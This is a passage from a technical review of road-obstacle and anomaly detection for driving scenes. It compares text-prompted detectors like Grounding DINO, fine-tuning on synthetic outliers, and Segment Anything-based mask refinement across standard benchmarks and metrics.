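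Pixel AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found rose from 67.4 to 75.0 with these phrases. Adding phrases can only lower the probabilities of the known names, so the filter keeps every gap it kept before and may keep more. The gain therefore means that CLIP had been matching real obstacles to known objects when the 19 names were the only options. The generic phrases changed nothing on the validation images of RoadObstacle21 and added 0.3 points on RoadAnomaly.

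## What happens when a detector is simply asked for unusual objects?

VL4AD and Clipomaly use text to compute an anomaly score or to name an unknown object. A simpler method is to give a text-prompted detector the phrase "unusual objects" and treat every box it returns as an alarm. Ilyas and colleagues tried this in 2024 to find out whether large training sets had already solved the unknown-object problem.

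The comparison used four open-vocabulary detectors without further training. MDETR had been trained on Visual Genome, COCO and Flickr30k, three collections of everyday photographs. YOLO-World, OmDet-Turbo and Grounding DINO had been trained on Objects365, which has boxes for 365 everyday classes, and GoldG, which links boxes to phrases in captions. Grounding DINO's training data also included about four million captioned images.

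The test sets were RoadObstacle21, RoadAnomaly21 and the original Lost and Found test split, which still includes people among its obstacles. On RoadObstacle21, Ilyas and colleagues first prompted the model for the road and used that region to filter its boxes. These are the box AP values for three prompts on that dataset:

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet-Turbo | YOLO-World | MDETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
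| "foreground objects" | 48.3 | 19.5 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| "objects on road" | 39.8 | 28.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| "unexpected objects on road" | 15.2 | 19.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With its best prompt, Grounding DINO found 457 of the 557 obstacles, in images that include night and snow. But adding the word "unexpected" to "objects on road" lowered its score by almost 25 points. The model may be unable to distinguish unexpected objects on a road from ordinary ones, but these scores are weak evidence of that, partly because of how the detector uses a phrase.

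### From a phrase to boxes

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, describe a detector that mixes text and image features at every stage. (The "DINO" in its name is an object detector, unrelated to the DINOv2 backbone.) It works as follows:

1. An image backbone produces feature vectors for more than 10,000 locations at several scales. BERT, a language model, produces a vector for each word or word fragment of the prompt.
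2. Six layers of attention let the image features draw on the text and the text features draw on the image. The same photograph therefore gets different features under different prompts.
3. Each location i gets a relevance score r(i) = maxⱼ (xᵢ · tⱼ), where xᵢ is its image vector and tⱼ is the vector of word j. The 900 locations with the highest scores become candidates.
4. Six more layers refine a box around each candidate, again using both image and text.
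5. The model compares each finished candidate with every word. Users normally take the highest word score as the box's confidence.

The maximum in step 3 means that a location needs to match only one word well. Here are some invented scores for "unexpected objects on road", leaving out the word "on":

| Location | "unexpected" | "objects" | "road" | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| crate | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
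| parked car | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| bare asphalt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The asphalt ranks first because it matches "road", and the car outranks the crate even though the crate is a better match for "unexpected". The calculation doesn't require a box to match every word in the phrase. The word "unexpected" can still affect the ranking because BERT adjusts each word's vector to its neighbours, giving "objects" a different vector after "unexpected" than on its own. Whether that change favours crates over cars depends on the training data, and captions mostly describe what is visible, not whether it belongs there.

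### Does Grounding DINO understand "unexpected"?

An example image in the 2024 study suggests that simply asking for unusual objects doesn't work. Given the prompt "unusual items found on an isolated road", Grounding DINO put boxes around ordinary cars. *UN-DETR* (2024) reports a similar weakness outside road scenes, where the detector performed poorly with the prompt "unknown object" and needed more specific descriptions.

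The Lost and Found results complicate this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues tested four prompts at four of the dataset's five locations. Besides box AP, they measured AP with a required overlap of only 10%, at which even a box nine times too large can count as correct. The table gives averages over the four locations for Grounding DINO:

| Prompt | AP at 10% overlap | Box AP |
| --- | --- | --- |
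| "objects" | 36.3 | 26.2 |
| "unexpected items" | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| "unusual items unexpectedly found along an isolated road" | 37.6 | 4.2 |
| "unexpected items abandoned scattered along a road" | 25.5 | 4.2 |

"Unexpected items" scores only about 4 points lower than "objects" in box AP, so the word "unexpected" isn't always harmful. The third prompt, which contains both "unusual" and "unexpectedly", has a very low box AP but slightly beats "objects" at 10% overlap, so the detector found roughly the right places but drew boxes that fitted badly.

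The pattern is similar on RoadObstacle21. When the required overlap was 50%, "objects on road" had an AP of 72.7, compared with 76.8 for "foreground objects". At 75% overlap, the scores were 37.5 and 52.1, and "unexpected objects on road" scored only 7.7. Perhaps mentioning the road makes the detector draw boxes that include some of the surface around the object, though nobody seems to have tested this.

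A follow-up from the same group, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), shows that a prompt can fail even when it doesn't refer to surprise. The evaluation covers 179 Lost and Found images, each with one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. In this table, an object counts as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.1 overlaps it by more than 50%.

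| Prompt | Grounding DINO: found, of 179 | Grounding DINO: box AP | YOLO-World: box AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "object" | 154 | 54.9 | 12.1 |
| "object . animal . person" | 167 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| "object on the street" | 162 | 22.9 | 49.1 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 118 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| "something on the street" | 100 | 2.6 | 7.5 |

"Something on the street" scored 2.6, though it should be as easy to understand as "object on the street". YOLO-World shows nearly the opposite pattern to Grounding DINO on the first and third prompts. These differences seem to come more from accidents of each model's training than from a consistent interpretation of the wording.

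The prompt "object . animal . person" found the most objects, yet its box AP was less than a third of that for "object". Its boxes were accurate enough, but it produced 2,540 false detections, compared with 1,888 for "object", and many of them evidently had higher confidence than the detections of real obstacles. A low box AP can therefore result from missed objects, loose boxes or poor confidence ranking, and the prompt affects all three.

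None of this shows that Grounding DINO understands "unexpected". A proper test would put a crate and a car on the same road and check whether the word raises the detector's confidence in the crate relative to the car. RoadObstacle21 can't provide that test, because all its obstacles are unknown objects and a detector that reports everything standing on the road would get a perfect score. The best-scoring prompt, "foreground objects", doesn't distinguish between known and unknown objects. The 48.3 is evidence that Grounding DINO is good at finding objects on roads. PixOOD's best obstacle scores similarly came from comparing patches only with road and sidewalk.

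### Ordinary detectors on the same obstacles

Most detectors are trained to ignore everything outside their class list, so they may not draw a box around an unknown object. Ilyas and colleagues compared the prompted models with YOLOv8, an ordinary detector trained on the 80 classes of COCO, and with VOS, a method designed for unknown objects. VOS generates artificial outliers in feature space and uses them to train a detector to score boxes as known or unknown.

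| Method, on RoadObstacle21 | Box AP | Found | Missed | False detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO, two prompts combined | 48.5 | 457 | 100 | 350 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 28.4 | 278 | 279 | 39 |
| YOLOv8 | 21.5 | 412 | 145 | 3,994 |
| YOLO-World | 7.2 | 164 | 393 | 359 |
| VOS | 2.2 | 56 | 501 | 91 |

YOLOv8 found almost as many obstacles as Grounding DINO but raised more than eleven times as many false detections. It takes no prompts, so it couldn't use the prompted road filter. COCO's classes include bottles and teddy bears, and RoadObstacle21 contains bottles and stuffed toys, so YOLOv8 was also trained on some of these kinds of objects. YOLO-World adds text input and more training data to a YOLOv8 backbone, yet it scored a third as high as YOLOv8. Broad training with text isn't enough by itself, at least with these prompts.

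VOS fails because it only judges boxes that the detector has already proposed, and the detector seldom proposes one for an unknown object. In 2026 the group retrained VOS on nuImages, a large set of street photographs, and VOS found 16 of the 557 obstacles. A detector trained on the same images without VOS found 142 when every box it drew counted as an alarm.

The prompted detector also did far better than methods adapted from anomaly segmentation. On the OoDIS leaderboard of December 2024, Ilyas's entry had a box AP of 36.2, followed by 11.1 for UGainS, which uses Segment Anything, and 1.2 for Mask2Anomaly. The ranking gives every image equal weight, so RoadObstacle21 accounts for more than half of it. Mask2Anomaly had a pixel AP of 93.3 on RoadObstacle21 but, according to Nekrasov and colleagues, a box AP of 1.3, because its boxes don't match individual objects well enough even though it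 marks nearly all the right pixels.

Putting "foreground objects" and "objects on road" into one Grounding DINO prompt reduced box AP to 21.9, below either phrase alone. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran the detector separately for each phrase, took a weighted average of the confidences and deleted duplicate boxes. This gave a box AP of 48.5, only 0.2 more than the better phrase alone.

### Flocks, small objects and gutters

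On RoadAnomaly21, where most objects are large, Grounding DINO fell to 19.5 and OmDet-Turbo to 11.3, both lower than on RoadObstacle21. YOLO-World and MDETR improved to 21.2 and 14.9, but none of the four scored well. Combining two prompts raised Grounding DINO's score to 22.7, and it found 322 of 739 objects.

Much of the problem is how objects are counted. Pixel-level evaluation divides the unknown objects in RoadAnomaly21 into 262 connected regions, but Nekrasov and colleagues labelled 739 separate objects, because some flocks contain several dozen sheep. If a detector draws one box around 30 sheep, box AP counts up to 30 misses and a false alarm, although a car would still brake. Ilyas and colleagues also saw boxes that covered the entire image when an animal filled nearly half of it. So a box AP of about 20 on this dataset doesn't mean that the detectors failed to notice four fifths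 of the animals.

Small objects are a more serious weakness. On RoadObstacle21, Grounding DINO with combined prompts had a box AP of 84.1 for large objects, 71.2 for medium and 35.9 for small. YOLO-World dropped from 47.2 for large objects to 0.6 for small ones. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Grounding DINO reached 22.7 and none of the other three got above 6.

Many false detections on Lost and Found were duplicate boxes around the same object. Others were gutters, roadside drains and, for Grounding DINO and OmDet-Turbo, paint on the road. A drain cover is a reasonable match for the prompt "objects". The prompt doesn't specify which visible things matter to a car, and the detectors don't use the class list that defines an anomaly in these benchmarks. Adding exclusions to the prompt didn't help, because the detectors tended to detect the excluded objects anyway.

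Mütze and colleagues used an image generator to paint new objects into street scenes and looked for a pattern in the misses. When they put different objects in the same place, the scenes with many misses stayed largely the same. They then painted objects of a fixed size at random positions on the road and found areas where Grounding DINO repeatedly missed them, even when the object was always a robot. These areas changed with the scene, the prompt and the model.

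If this holds for real objects, some misses depend more on where an object is than on what it is. But an image generator may also draw objects badly, or fail to draw them, more often in some places than in others. Misses also agreed much less between real and generated objects (rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.61) than among the four generated sets (about 0.9 or higher).

### Prompts chosen by trial

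The main weakness of the 2024 study is how its prompts were chosen. Ilyas and colleagues refined them by trying out phrases separately for each dataset, and for each location in Lost and Found. Their overall Lost and Found score of 25.4 averages the best prompt's score at each of the five locations. At the fifth, the obstacles are people, and the prompt was "living beings". People are a known class, so that part of the score doesn't measure detection of unknown objects.

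On RoadAnomaly21, the four-model comparison used the prompt "foreground big objects . sheep . animals". Ilyas and colleagues explain that they added "sheep" and "animals" because the dataset contains so many of them and they wanted to help the models separate the animals in a flock. The combined-prompt version left out "sheep" but kept "animals", and did better. Choosing these words required knowing what was in the test set, which is the same difficulty as with VL4AD, where typing "caravan" fixed a failure that someone had already seen there.

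Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results raises the score considerably. In the 2025 comparison, Grounding DINO scored 54.9 with its best prompt but averaged only 20.4 across all five. Developers could choose a prompt on validation images, but the best prompt changed from dataset to dataset, so their choice might not work as well on a new road. The 22.7 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found is somewhat more reliable, because Ilyas and colleagues submitted only the plain prompt "objects" and the test images are hidden. However, those images come from the same source as Lost and Found.

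Long lists of names don't avoid the problem. *UNCOVER* (2024) tests Grounding DINO and YOLO-World with about fifty terms for unknown objects, from "pallet" to "helicopter", and notes that such models react differently to each text prompt. The terms include "bicycle", which it also lists as a known class. Zhao and colleagues similarly add 150 selected names to the 19 known classes.

### Fine-tuning instead of prompting

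The best box AP results of 2026 come from training a detector to report unknown objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street and had an image generator paint them into driving photographs. They used Grounding DINO to tighten the box around each new object and to catch cases in which the generator had replaced a car with another car. They then fine-tuned several detectors on these images with one extra class for everything unknown.

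| Method | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO, prompted (2024) | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-50 detector, fine-tuned (2026) | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| Swin-L detector, fine-tuned (2026) | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned (2026) | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The ResNet-50 detector has no text input and started from COCO training, yet it equals or beats the prompted Grounding DINO on every dataset. Without the painted objects, the same type of detector scored only 12.0 on RoadObstacle21 and 2.4 on RoadAnomaly21. Broad pretraining and stand-in outliers therefore seem to be partly interchangeable here: either one can take a detector from near failure to a box AP of about 48 on road obstacles. Using both adds another 7 points. (The fine-tuned Grounding DINO also had wider pretraining than the one tested in 2024, so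 fine-tuning may not deserve all the credit.)

This study also comes close to testing whether a detector finds only the kinds of objects it trained on. Of the 90 object names on ChatGPT's list, 20 also occur in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered the ResNet-50 detector's scores by at most 1.5 points. Fine-tuned Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it lost 4.1 when Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues instead removed 20 names that don't occur in the tests, so the loss probably reflects less variety in training. These results are good evidence that what the detectors learn transfers to new objects, though some animals stayed in the training set when others were removed.

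Wording mattered even after fine-tuning. Renaming the extra class from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised Grounding DINO's score on RoadAnomaly21 from 21.4 to 26.9 but lowered it on Lost and Found from 27.4 to 25.7. The group preferred "anomaly" partly because BERT places it close to "obstacle". But "obstacle on the street" was among the worst prompts in the 2025 comparison, so closeness in BERT is a poor predictor of which prompts work well.

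### Newer prompted models and multimodal language models

No one seems to have published a test of SAM 3 or a newer version of Grounding DINO with a generic prompt for unknown objects on a road anomaly benchmark. SAFe uses SAM 3 on such benchmarks, but its text prompts name normal surfaces such as "road". *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) runs SAM 3 on driving images to find named classes. The model card in *SAM 3* (2025) lists complex text queries and referring expressions as unsupported, so the model may not be able to handle a prompt like "unexpected objects on the road".

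Results on general detection datasets in *Grounding DINO 1.5* (2024) show that prompting can still fall far short of what the detector can learn. The Pro version scored 4.4 on parking-lot images when prompted and 96.5 after fine-tuning. On pet photographs, it scored 61.6 when the labels were species and 0.9 when they were breeds.

Multimodal language models, which take images and answer in text, might be better at judging what is unusual because they can consider the whole scene. However, no scores for them on RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 or Lost and Found appear to have been published. Reichard and colleagues mention that Elhafsi and colleagues had used a language model to identify anomalous objects in driving scenes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines an open-vocabulary detector with language models and tests them on real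 cases where autonomous vehicles failed, but its comparison is qualitative.

The nearest quantitative evidence comes from surveillance video. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked multimodal LLMs to classify footage as normal or anomalous without training them for the task. The models were strongly biased towards "normal", so their alarms were usually right but they missed many anomalies. Prompted Grounding DINO, by contrast, tends to produce false alarms at low confidence thresholds. Surveillance anomalies are mostly unusual behaviour, though, so the result may not apply to detecting a crate on a road.

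## What does Segment Anything add, and what must tell it where to look?

Segment Anything (SAM) directly outlines objects, while Grounding DINO draws boxes around them and most anomaly methods score pixels. SAM's training set contains more than a billion masks, without class names, on 11 million images, so it can outline many objects that no driving dataset lists.

An image encoder processes the picture once, a prompt encoder turns each point or box into vectors, and a small mask decoder combines their outputs. A point on a tyre could refer to the tyre, the wheel or the whole truck, so the decoder outputs three masks per point, each with a predicted quality score. Software usually keeps the mask with the highest score.

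SAM's estimate of mask quality cannot replace an anomaly score. In *UGainS*, Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues (2023) placed one point on every labelled obstacle in the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Ranking the resulting masks by SAM's quality estimate gave a pixel AP of only 8.4, while ranking them by their average RbA score gave 70.5. A point on a tiny obstacle probably sometimes produces a clean mask of the surrounding road, which SAM rates as highly as a clean mask of an obstacle.

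### How masks repair a score map

Converting an anomaly score map into regions requires a threshold, and the resulting regions are often fragmented. *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (2023) shows this fragmentation for PEBAL and RPL. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) shows it for UEM, where a low threshold produces false regions and a high one loses parts of the obstacle.

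Suppose a crate covers 1,000 pixels. The 450 pixels near its edges score 0.9, and the 550 on its plain front score 0.4. Three 100-pixel patches of road also score 0.9, and the rest of the road scores 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 flags only 45% of the crate, so the crate counts as found at just four of the eleven overlap thresholds used in component F1. The three road patches become false alarms.

Averaging the scores inside each mask gives:

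| Mask | Pixels | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| crate | 1,000 | 0.625 |
| road, including the three false patches | 500,000 | 0.051 |
| road and crate together, if the crate has no mask of its own | 501,000 | 0.052 |

With the first two masks, a threshold of 0.5 flags the whole crate and none of the road. In the last row, averaging removes the crate along with the false patches, as it would any obstacle without its own mask.

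### Letting an anomaly score place the prompts

The most direct solution is to put prompts where an existing detector gives high scores. S2M, the method in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, uses a prompt generator to turn the score map into boxes around likely unknown objects. A promptable segmentation model then turns each box into a mask. Unlike a single point, a box also indicates the object's approximate size.

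The abstract of *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* claims average improvements of about 20% in overlap and 40% in mean component F1 over earlier methods. S2M needs no threshold on the pixel scores, but it still depends on them, because an obstacle that scores as low as the road gives the prompt generator nothing to enclose. (The supplement to *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* calls S2M the first prompt-based method for this task, but UGainS had appeared about three months earlier.)

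UGainS uses points instead of boxes:

1. Compute the RbA map with a Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes. RbA adds up the support for all known classes at a pixel and reverses the sign. A kerb between road and sidewalk therefore gets a low anomaly score even without VL4AD's merged classes.
2. Keep the pixels above a threshold and choose 50 of them by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the pixel farthest from those already chosen.
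3. Prompt SAM with each point and keep the best of its three masks.
4. Give each mask the average RbA score of its pixels, and delete duplicate masks.
5. Add the mask scores to the original RbA map.

Nekrasov and colleagues also tried the procedure with other pixel scores. The table gives results on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Mahalanobis distance measures how far features lie from those of the known classes, taking into account the spread of the known classes' features. DenseHybrid is a 2022 method that trains on outliers.

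| Pixel score | Pixel AP: alone / with UGainS | FPR95: alone / with UGainS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| maximum softmax | 4.6 / 10.3 | 40.6 / 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.8 / 30.3 | 9.5 / 13.3 |
| maximised entropy | 41.3 / 48.0 | 37.7 / 37.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 69.8 / 71.2 | 5.1 / 5.8 |
| RbA | 75.6 / 80.1 | 7.5 / 6.6 |

Adding SAM raises pixel AP for every anomaly score, but the weak ones still perform poorly. SAM improves the outlines of objects the detector has already found but does little to identify which objects are unknown. FPR95 gets worse for every score except RbA, so the hardest obstacle pixels usually don't benefit.

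SAM's masks can partly make up for a lack of outlier training. RbA trained without stand-in outliers scored 59.5 on the same images, and UGainS raised that to 70.9 by adding SAM's masks. Outlier training alone raised RbA to 75.6. On these small obstacles, the masks therefore added about 11 points, compared with about 16 from outlier training.

Many obstacles never receive a prompt. The validation images contain 188 obstacles, and the 50 points per image landed on 135 of them (71.8%). When the points were chosen at random from the high-scoring pixels, a larger share of the points landed on obstacles (57% against 35%), but they reached only 113 obstacles because large ones received most of the points.

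Pixel AP does not reveal most of these misses. Nekrasov and colleagues calculate that a method could segment only the 25 largest obstacles and still reach a pixel AP of 69.0, but its instance AP would be 13.8. Instance AP is like box AP but compares masks instead of boxes. UGainS had an instance AP of 29.8.

### Scoring every proposed mask

Shoeb and colleagues reversed the order. Their segment-level method first asks SAM for masks all over the image and then decides which of them are obstacles:

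1. Place a regular grid of points over the image and prompt SAM with each one. Remove low-quality masks, duplicates and masks outside the region of interest.
2. For each remaining mask, take a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside the mask decoder. The image encoder's features are the same for every prompt, whereas the decoder's features also depend on which object the point selected.
3. Compare the vector with two stored sets of 10,000 vectors each, one from free-space segments such as road and one from obstacles.
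4. Average the cosine similarities to the five closest vectors in each set, then divide the obstacle average by the free-space average. If the result is at least 1, call the segment an obstacle.
5. Treat everything else, including any area without a mask, as free space.

If a crate has an average similarity of 0.82 to its closest obstacle vectors and 0.74 to its closest free-space vectors, the ratio is 1.11, and the method reports an obstacle. A shadow with similarities of 0.70 and 0.85 has a ratio of 0.82 and counts as road. UEM's likelihood ratio works the same way but compares probability densities instead of similarities.

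The fixed cut-off of 1 removes the need to tune a threshold on validation images. Shoeb and colleagues also tried estimating real densities with mixtures of 50 Gaussians and with normalizing flows, neural networks that learn exact densities.

| Method | RoadObstacle21: pixel AP / FPR95 / component F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: pixel AP / FPR95 / component F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segment-level, nearest neighbours (2024) | 92.0 / 0.2 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100 / 72.6 |
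| Segment-level, Gaussian mixtures (2024) | 91.9 / 0.2 / 76.9 | 83.5 / not given / 69.2 |
| Segment-level, normalizing flows (2024) | 77.1 / 33.7 / 62.7 | 76.9 / not given / 61.0 |
| UNO (2024) | 93.2 / 0.2 / 77.7 | not reported |
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk only (2024) | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |

The flows separated the training segments best but did worst on the benchmarks, which suggests that they fitted the stored obstacles too closely.

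On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the component F1 of 72.6 is almost 11 points above the previous best in the paper's comparison. The improvement comes from avoiding false regions. On average, 95.9% of a predicted region lay on a real obstacle, compared with 59.7% for the previous best method. But the average overlap with real obstacles was lower, at 49.7% against 54.6%. The pattern is the same on RoadObstacle21, where UNO overlaps the real obstacles better but predicts less precise regions.

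Component F1 can also depend on how researchers turn a score map into regions. Shoeb and colleagues list UEM at 67.2 on RoadObstacle21 in their 2024 paper but at 43.3 in their 2025 survey. UEM's predictions may therefore be less fragmented than the survey's figure suggests.

This segment-level method is not evidence that SAM detects unknown objects without examples. Both stored sets come from an internal collection of labelled road obstacles that a test vehicle recorded in cities and on highways. These obstacles are probably much better stand-ins for unknown objects than pasted COCO animals, and some may be the same kinds of object as in the tests. The method also separates obstacles from free space rather than unknown objects from known ones, much like PixOOD when only road and sidewalk count as normal.

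### Why FPR95 can reach 100

The survey lists the method's FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown as 100.00, despite such precise regions. The 2024 paper leaves this entry blank and explains that the metric fails because more than 5% of the obstacles have no separate SAM segment, so the method treats them as free space by default.

Suppose the test images contain 100,000 obstacle pixels, of which 93,000 lie in masks that the method can score. Flagging all those masks finds 93% of the obstacle pixels, but FPR95 requires 95%. The remaining 7,000 pixels have the same default value as empty road, so no threshold can separate the two. Reaching 95% requires lowering the threshold to that value, which also flags all the road and raises the false-positive rate to 100%.

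On RoadObstacle21, the same method had an FPR95 of 0.2, presumably because the unmasked obstacles contained less than 5% of the obstacle pixels. A small change in the number of missed pixels can therefore move FPR95 from nearly perfect to the worst possible value. The paper explains the result by the number of obstacles missed, although FPR95 is calculated from pixels. Since the missed obstacles are mostly small, they probably make up well over 5% of all obstacles.

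The value of 100 exaggerates the false alarms a driver would experience, because the method produces few at its normal threshold. But it correctly shows that adjusting the threshold cannot recover the missed obstacles. A pixel method might give a missed crate a slightly higher score than the road, so a lower threshold could still find it, though it would also cause more false alarms.

UGainS avoids this failure by adding the original RbA map to the scored masks in step 5, so an obstacle without a mask still has its pixel score. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this reduced FPR95 from 99.5 with the scored masks alone to 6.6 and raised pixel AP from 73.3 to 80.1.

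### Denser prompts

If small objects fall between the grid points, a finer grid should find more of them. The table shows the chance that at least one point lands on a 20 by 20 pixel obstacle placed at random in a 2048 by 1024 image.

| Grid | Points | Spacing in pixels | Chance of a point on the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 64 by 32 | 20% |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 32 by 16 | 63% |
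| 128 by 128 | 16,384 | 16 by 8 | 100% |

Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of points. SAM encodes the image only once, but its decoder must process every point and produce three masks for each. The finest grid produces as many as 49,152 masks, from which duplicates must then be removed.

Nekrasov and colleagues prompted SAM with its standard 32 by 32 grid of points and scored each mask with RbA. FPR95 was good, at 5.2, so the masks must have covered most obstacle pixels. But instance AP was only 17.0, compared with 29.8 when the prompts were 50 points selected with RbA. A few large obstacles contain most of the pixels, so a grid can achieve a good FPR95 while missing many small obstacles.

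Extra prompts also create false detections. When Nekrasov and colleagues increased the number of point prompts selected with RbA from 50 to 300, instance AP fell from 29.8 to 24.4, and pixel AP fell slightly. Many of the additional masks were small regions along boundaries.

A point on the obstacle doesn't guarantee a good mask either. In the test with one point on every labelled obstacle, instance AP was 49.9 and FPR95 was 100 when SAM's quality estimate served as the score. The masks apparently left out more than 5% of the obstacle pixels. Shoeb and colleagues also mention that SAM fails to separate some small or ambiguous obstacles from their surroundings.

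Prompting only in uncertain regions saves work but misses objects elsewhere. Shoeb and colleagues point out that an obstacle gets no prompt if the detector confidently labels it as road. A grid of prompts can still reach such an obstacle if the obstacle is large enough. Combining grid masks with a pixel score, as SAFe does with SAM 3, should help with both problems.

Delić and colleagues measured what each part of that combination contributes on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The table gives pixel AP and FPR95.

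| Pixel method | Alone | Averaged over SAM 3 masks | Also lowering scores on "road", "sky" and similar surfaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNO | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.7 / 2.7 | 89.1 / 1.1 |
| PixOOD | 40.6 / 8.9 | 66.5 / 13.0 | 73.1 / 5.2 |
| SAFe | 60.4 / 2.5 | 77.2 / 6.7 | 81.3 / 11.0 |

Averaging raises AP for all three methods but worsens their FPR95. Delić and colleagues attribute the worse FPR95 to masks that spread high scores over normal areas. Small obstacles without their own masks could also worsen it, because averaging them with the road lowers their scores.

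Lowering the scores on ordinary surfaces improves FPR95 for UNO and PixOOD but worsens it for SAFe. If SAM 3's mask for "road" includes a small obstacle, SAFe gives that obstacle the lowest score in the image, so it can't be detected at any useful threshold. This would be the same failure as in the segment-level method, but Delić and colleagues don't test whether it explains SAFe's worse FPR95.

The newer combination, SAFe, outlines individual obstacles better than UGainS in Delić and colleagues' comparison on the OoDIS benchmark. Its instance AP is 41.7 on RoadObstacle21, against 27.2 for UGainS, and 32.6 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, against 27.1. SAFe also uses a newer SAM model and different pixel scores, so these results don't show that prompting with a grid is better than prompting with selected points.

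SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, about 5.8 of them for SAM 3. This is far too slow for a moving car, and a finer grid would make it slower.

### Retraining the decoder

Another option is to train SAM to use an anomaly map instead of converting the map into points or boxes. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SOTA, which gives the mask decoder RbA's score map, image features and information about the road's position. SOTA trains the decoder on Cityscapes images with COCO objects pasted into them. It uses low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

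The pixel AP values below show how much depends on this training:

| Version | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RbA alone | 85.4 | 70.8 |
| RbA map as a prompt, SAM unchanged | 85.9 | 70.5 |
| RbA map as a prompt, decoder retrained | 92.3 | 73.0 |
| full method | 92.5 | 76.1 |

Prompting an unchanged SAM with the whole score map brought almost no improvement. Retraining the decoder on the same input added more than 6 points on RoadAnomaly. Some of that gain may come from the additional outlier training rather than from what SAM had already learned about objects.

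In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, component F1 rose from 46.8 to 61.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and from 60.1 to 69.6 on RoadObstacle21. SOTA produces all its masks in one pass, so processing an image took 0.37 seconds instead of RbA's 0.18. Like UGainS, it also merges its output with the original anomaly map. (Zheng and colleagues report a pixel AP of 98.3 on RoadObstacle21, but Delić and colleagues list 91.9. The higher value may come from the small set of images with public labels.)

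### SAM 2 on video

An obstacle appears in many successive camera frames, so a method could use earlier frames to confirm or correct a detection. SAM 2 extends SAM with a memory of previous images and masks. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents two detectors built from SAM 2.

CC-SAM2 keeps SAM 2 frozen but trains a new decoder that outputs one mask for each known driving class. A pixel's anomaly score is the negative of its highest class output. HM2F-Video connects SAM 2's image encoder to a video version of Mask2Former. Neither was trained on stand-in outliers or needs prompts to find obstacles, because both flag pixels that fit no known class.

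Rai and colleagues tested them on four datasets: the original Lost and Found; SOS, the Street Obstacle Sequences from *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (2022), with about 1,000 frames in 20 sequences; LidarSOD, with 2,421 frames from India; and their own AsRO, with 12,480 frames from China that show traffic cones, tricycles, dustbins and similar objects.

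The table compares CC-SAM2 with the method that has the highest pixel AP among the older ones on each dataset:

| Dataset | CC-SAM2 (2025): pixel AP / FPR95 / component F1 | Older method: pixel AP / FPR95 / component F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost and Found | 57.8 / 6.2 / 14.7 | Mask2Former-Video: 60.5 / 27.3 / 37.3 |
| SOS | 79.2 / 3.7 / 28.1 | RbA: 86.2 / 7.7 / 7.5 |
| LidarSOD | 14.0 / 25.6 / 3.3 | EAM: 5.1 / 30.9 / 14.9 |
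| AsRO | 2.1 / 3.9 / 0.5 | EAM: 0.7 / 99.7 / 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, but its component F1 is poor. Even a simple max-logit score reached a component F1 of 44.3 on Lost and Found. Replacing SAM 2's decoder with one that outputs known classes may have lost the clean object masks that made SAM attractive.

HM2F-Video scored 54.0 on Lost and Found, with an FPR95 of 53.6. Its results on SOS are unclear. The main table gives a pixel AP of 1.2, but nearly the whole row matches the LidarSOD row, which suggests a copying error. In a separate set of experiments on SOS, its pixel AP was 53.9 with the encoder fine-tuned and 3.3 with it frozen. CC-SAM2's pixel AP on SOS also differs in those experiments, at 65.3 instead of 79.2.

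The older methods may also have scored lower in this comparison than they should. RbA scored 43.0 on Lost and Found, whereas the survey lists it at 79.3 on the filtered LostAndFound-NoKnown. The two tests differ in more than the filtering, but a gap this large makes CC-SAM2's advantage less certain.

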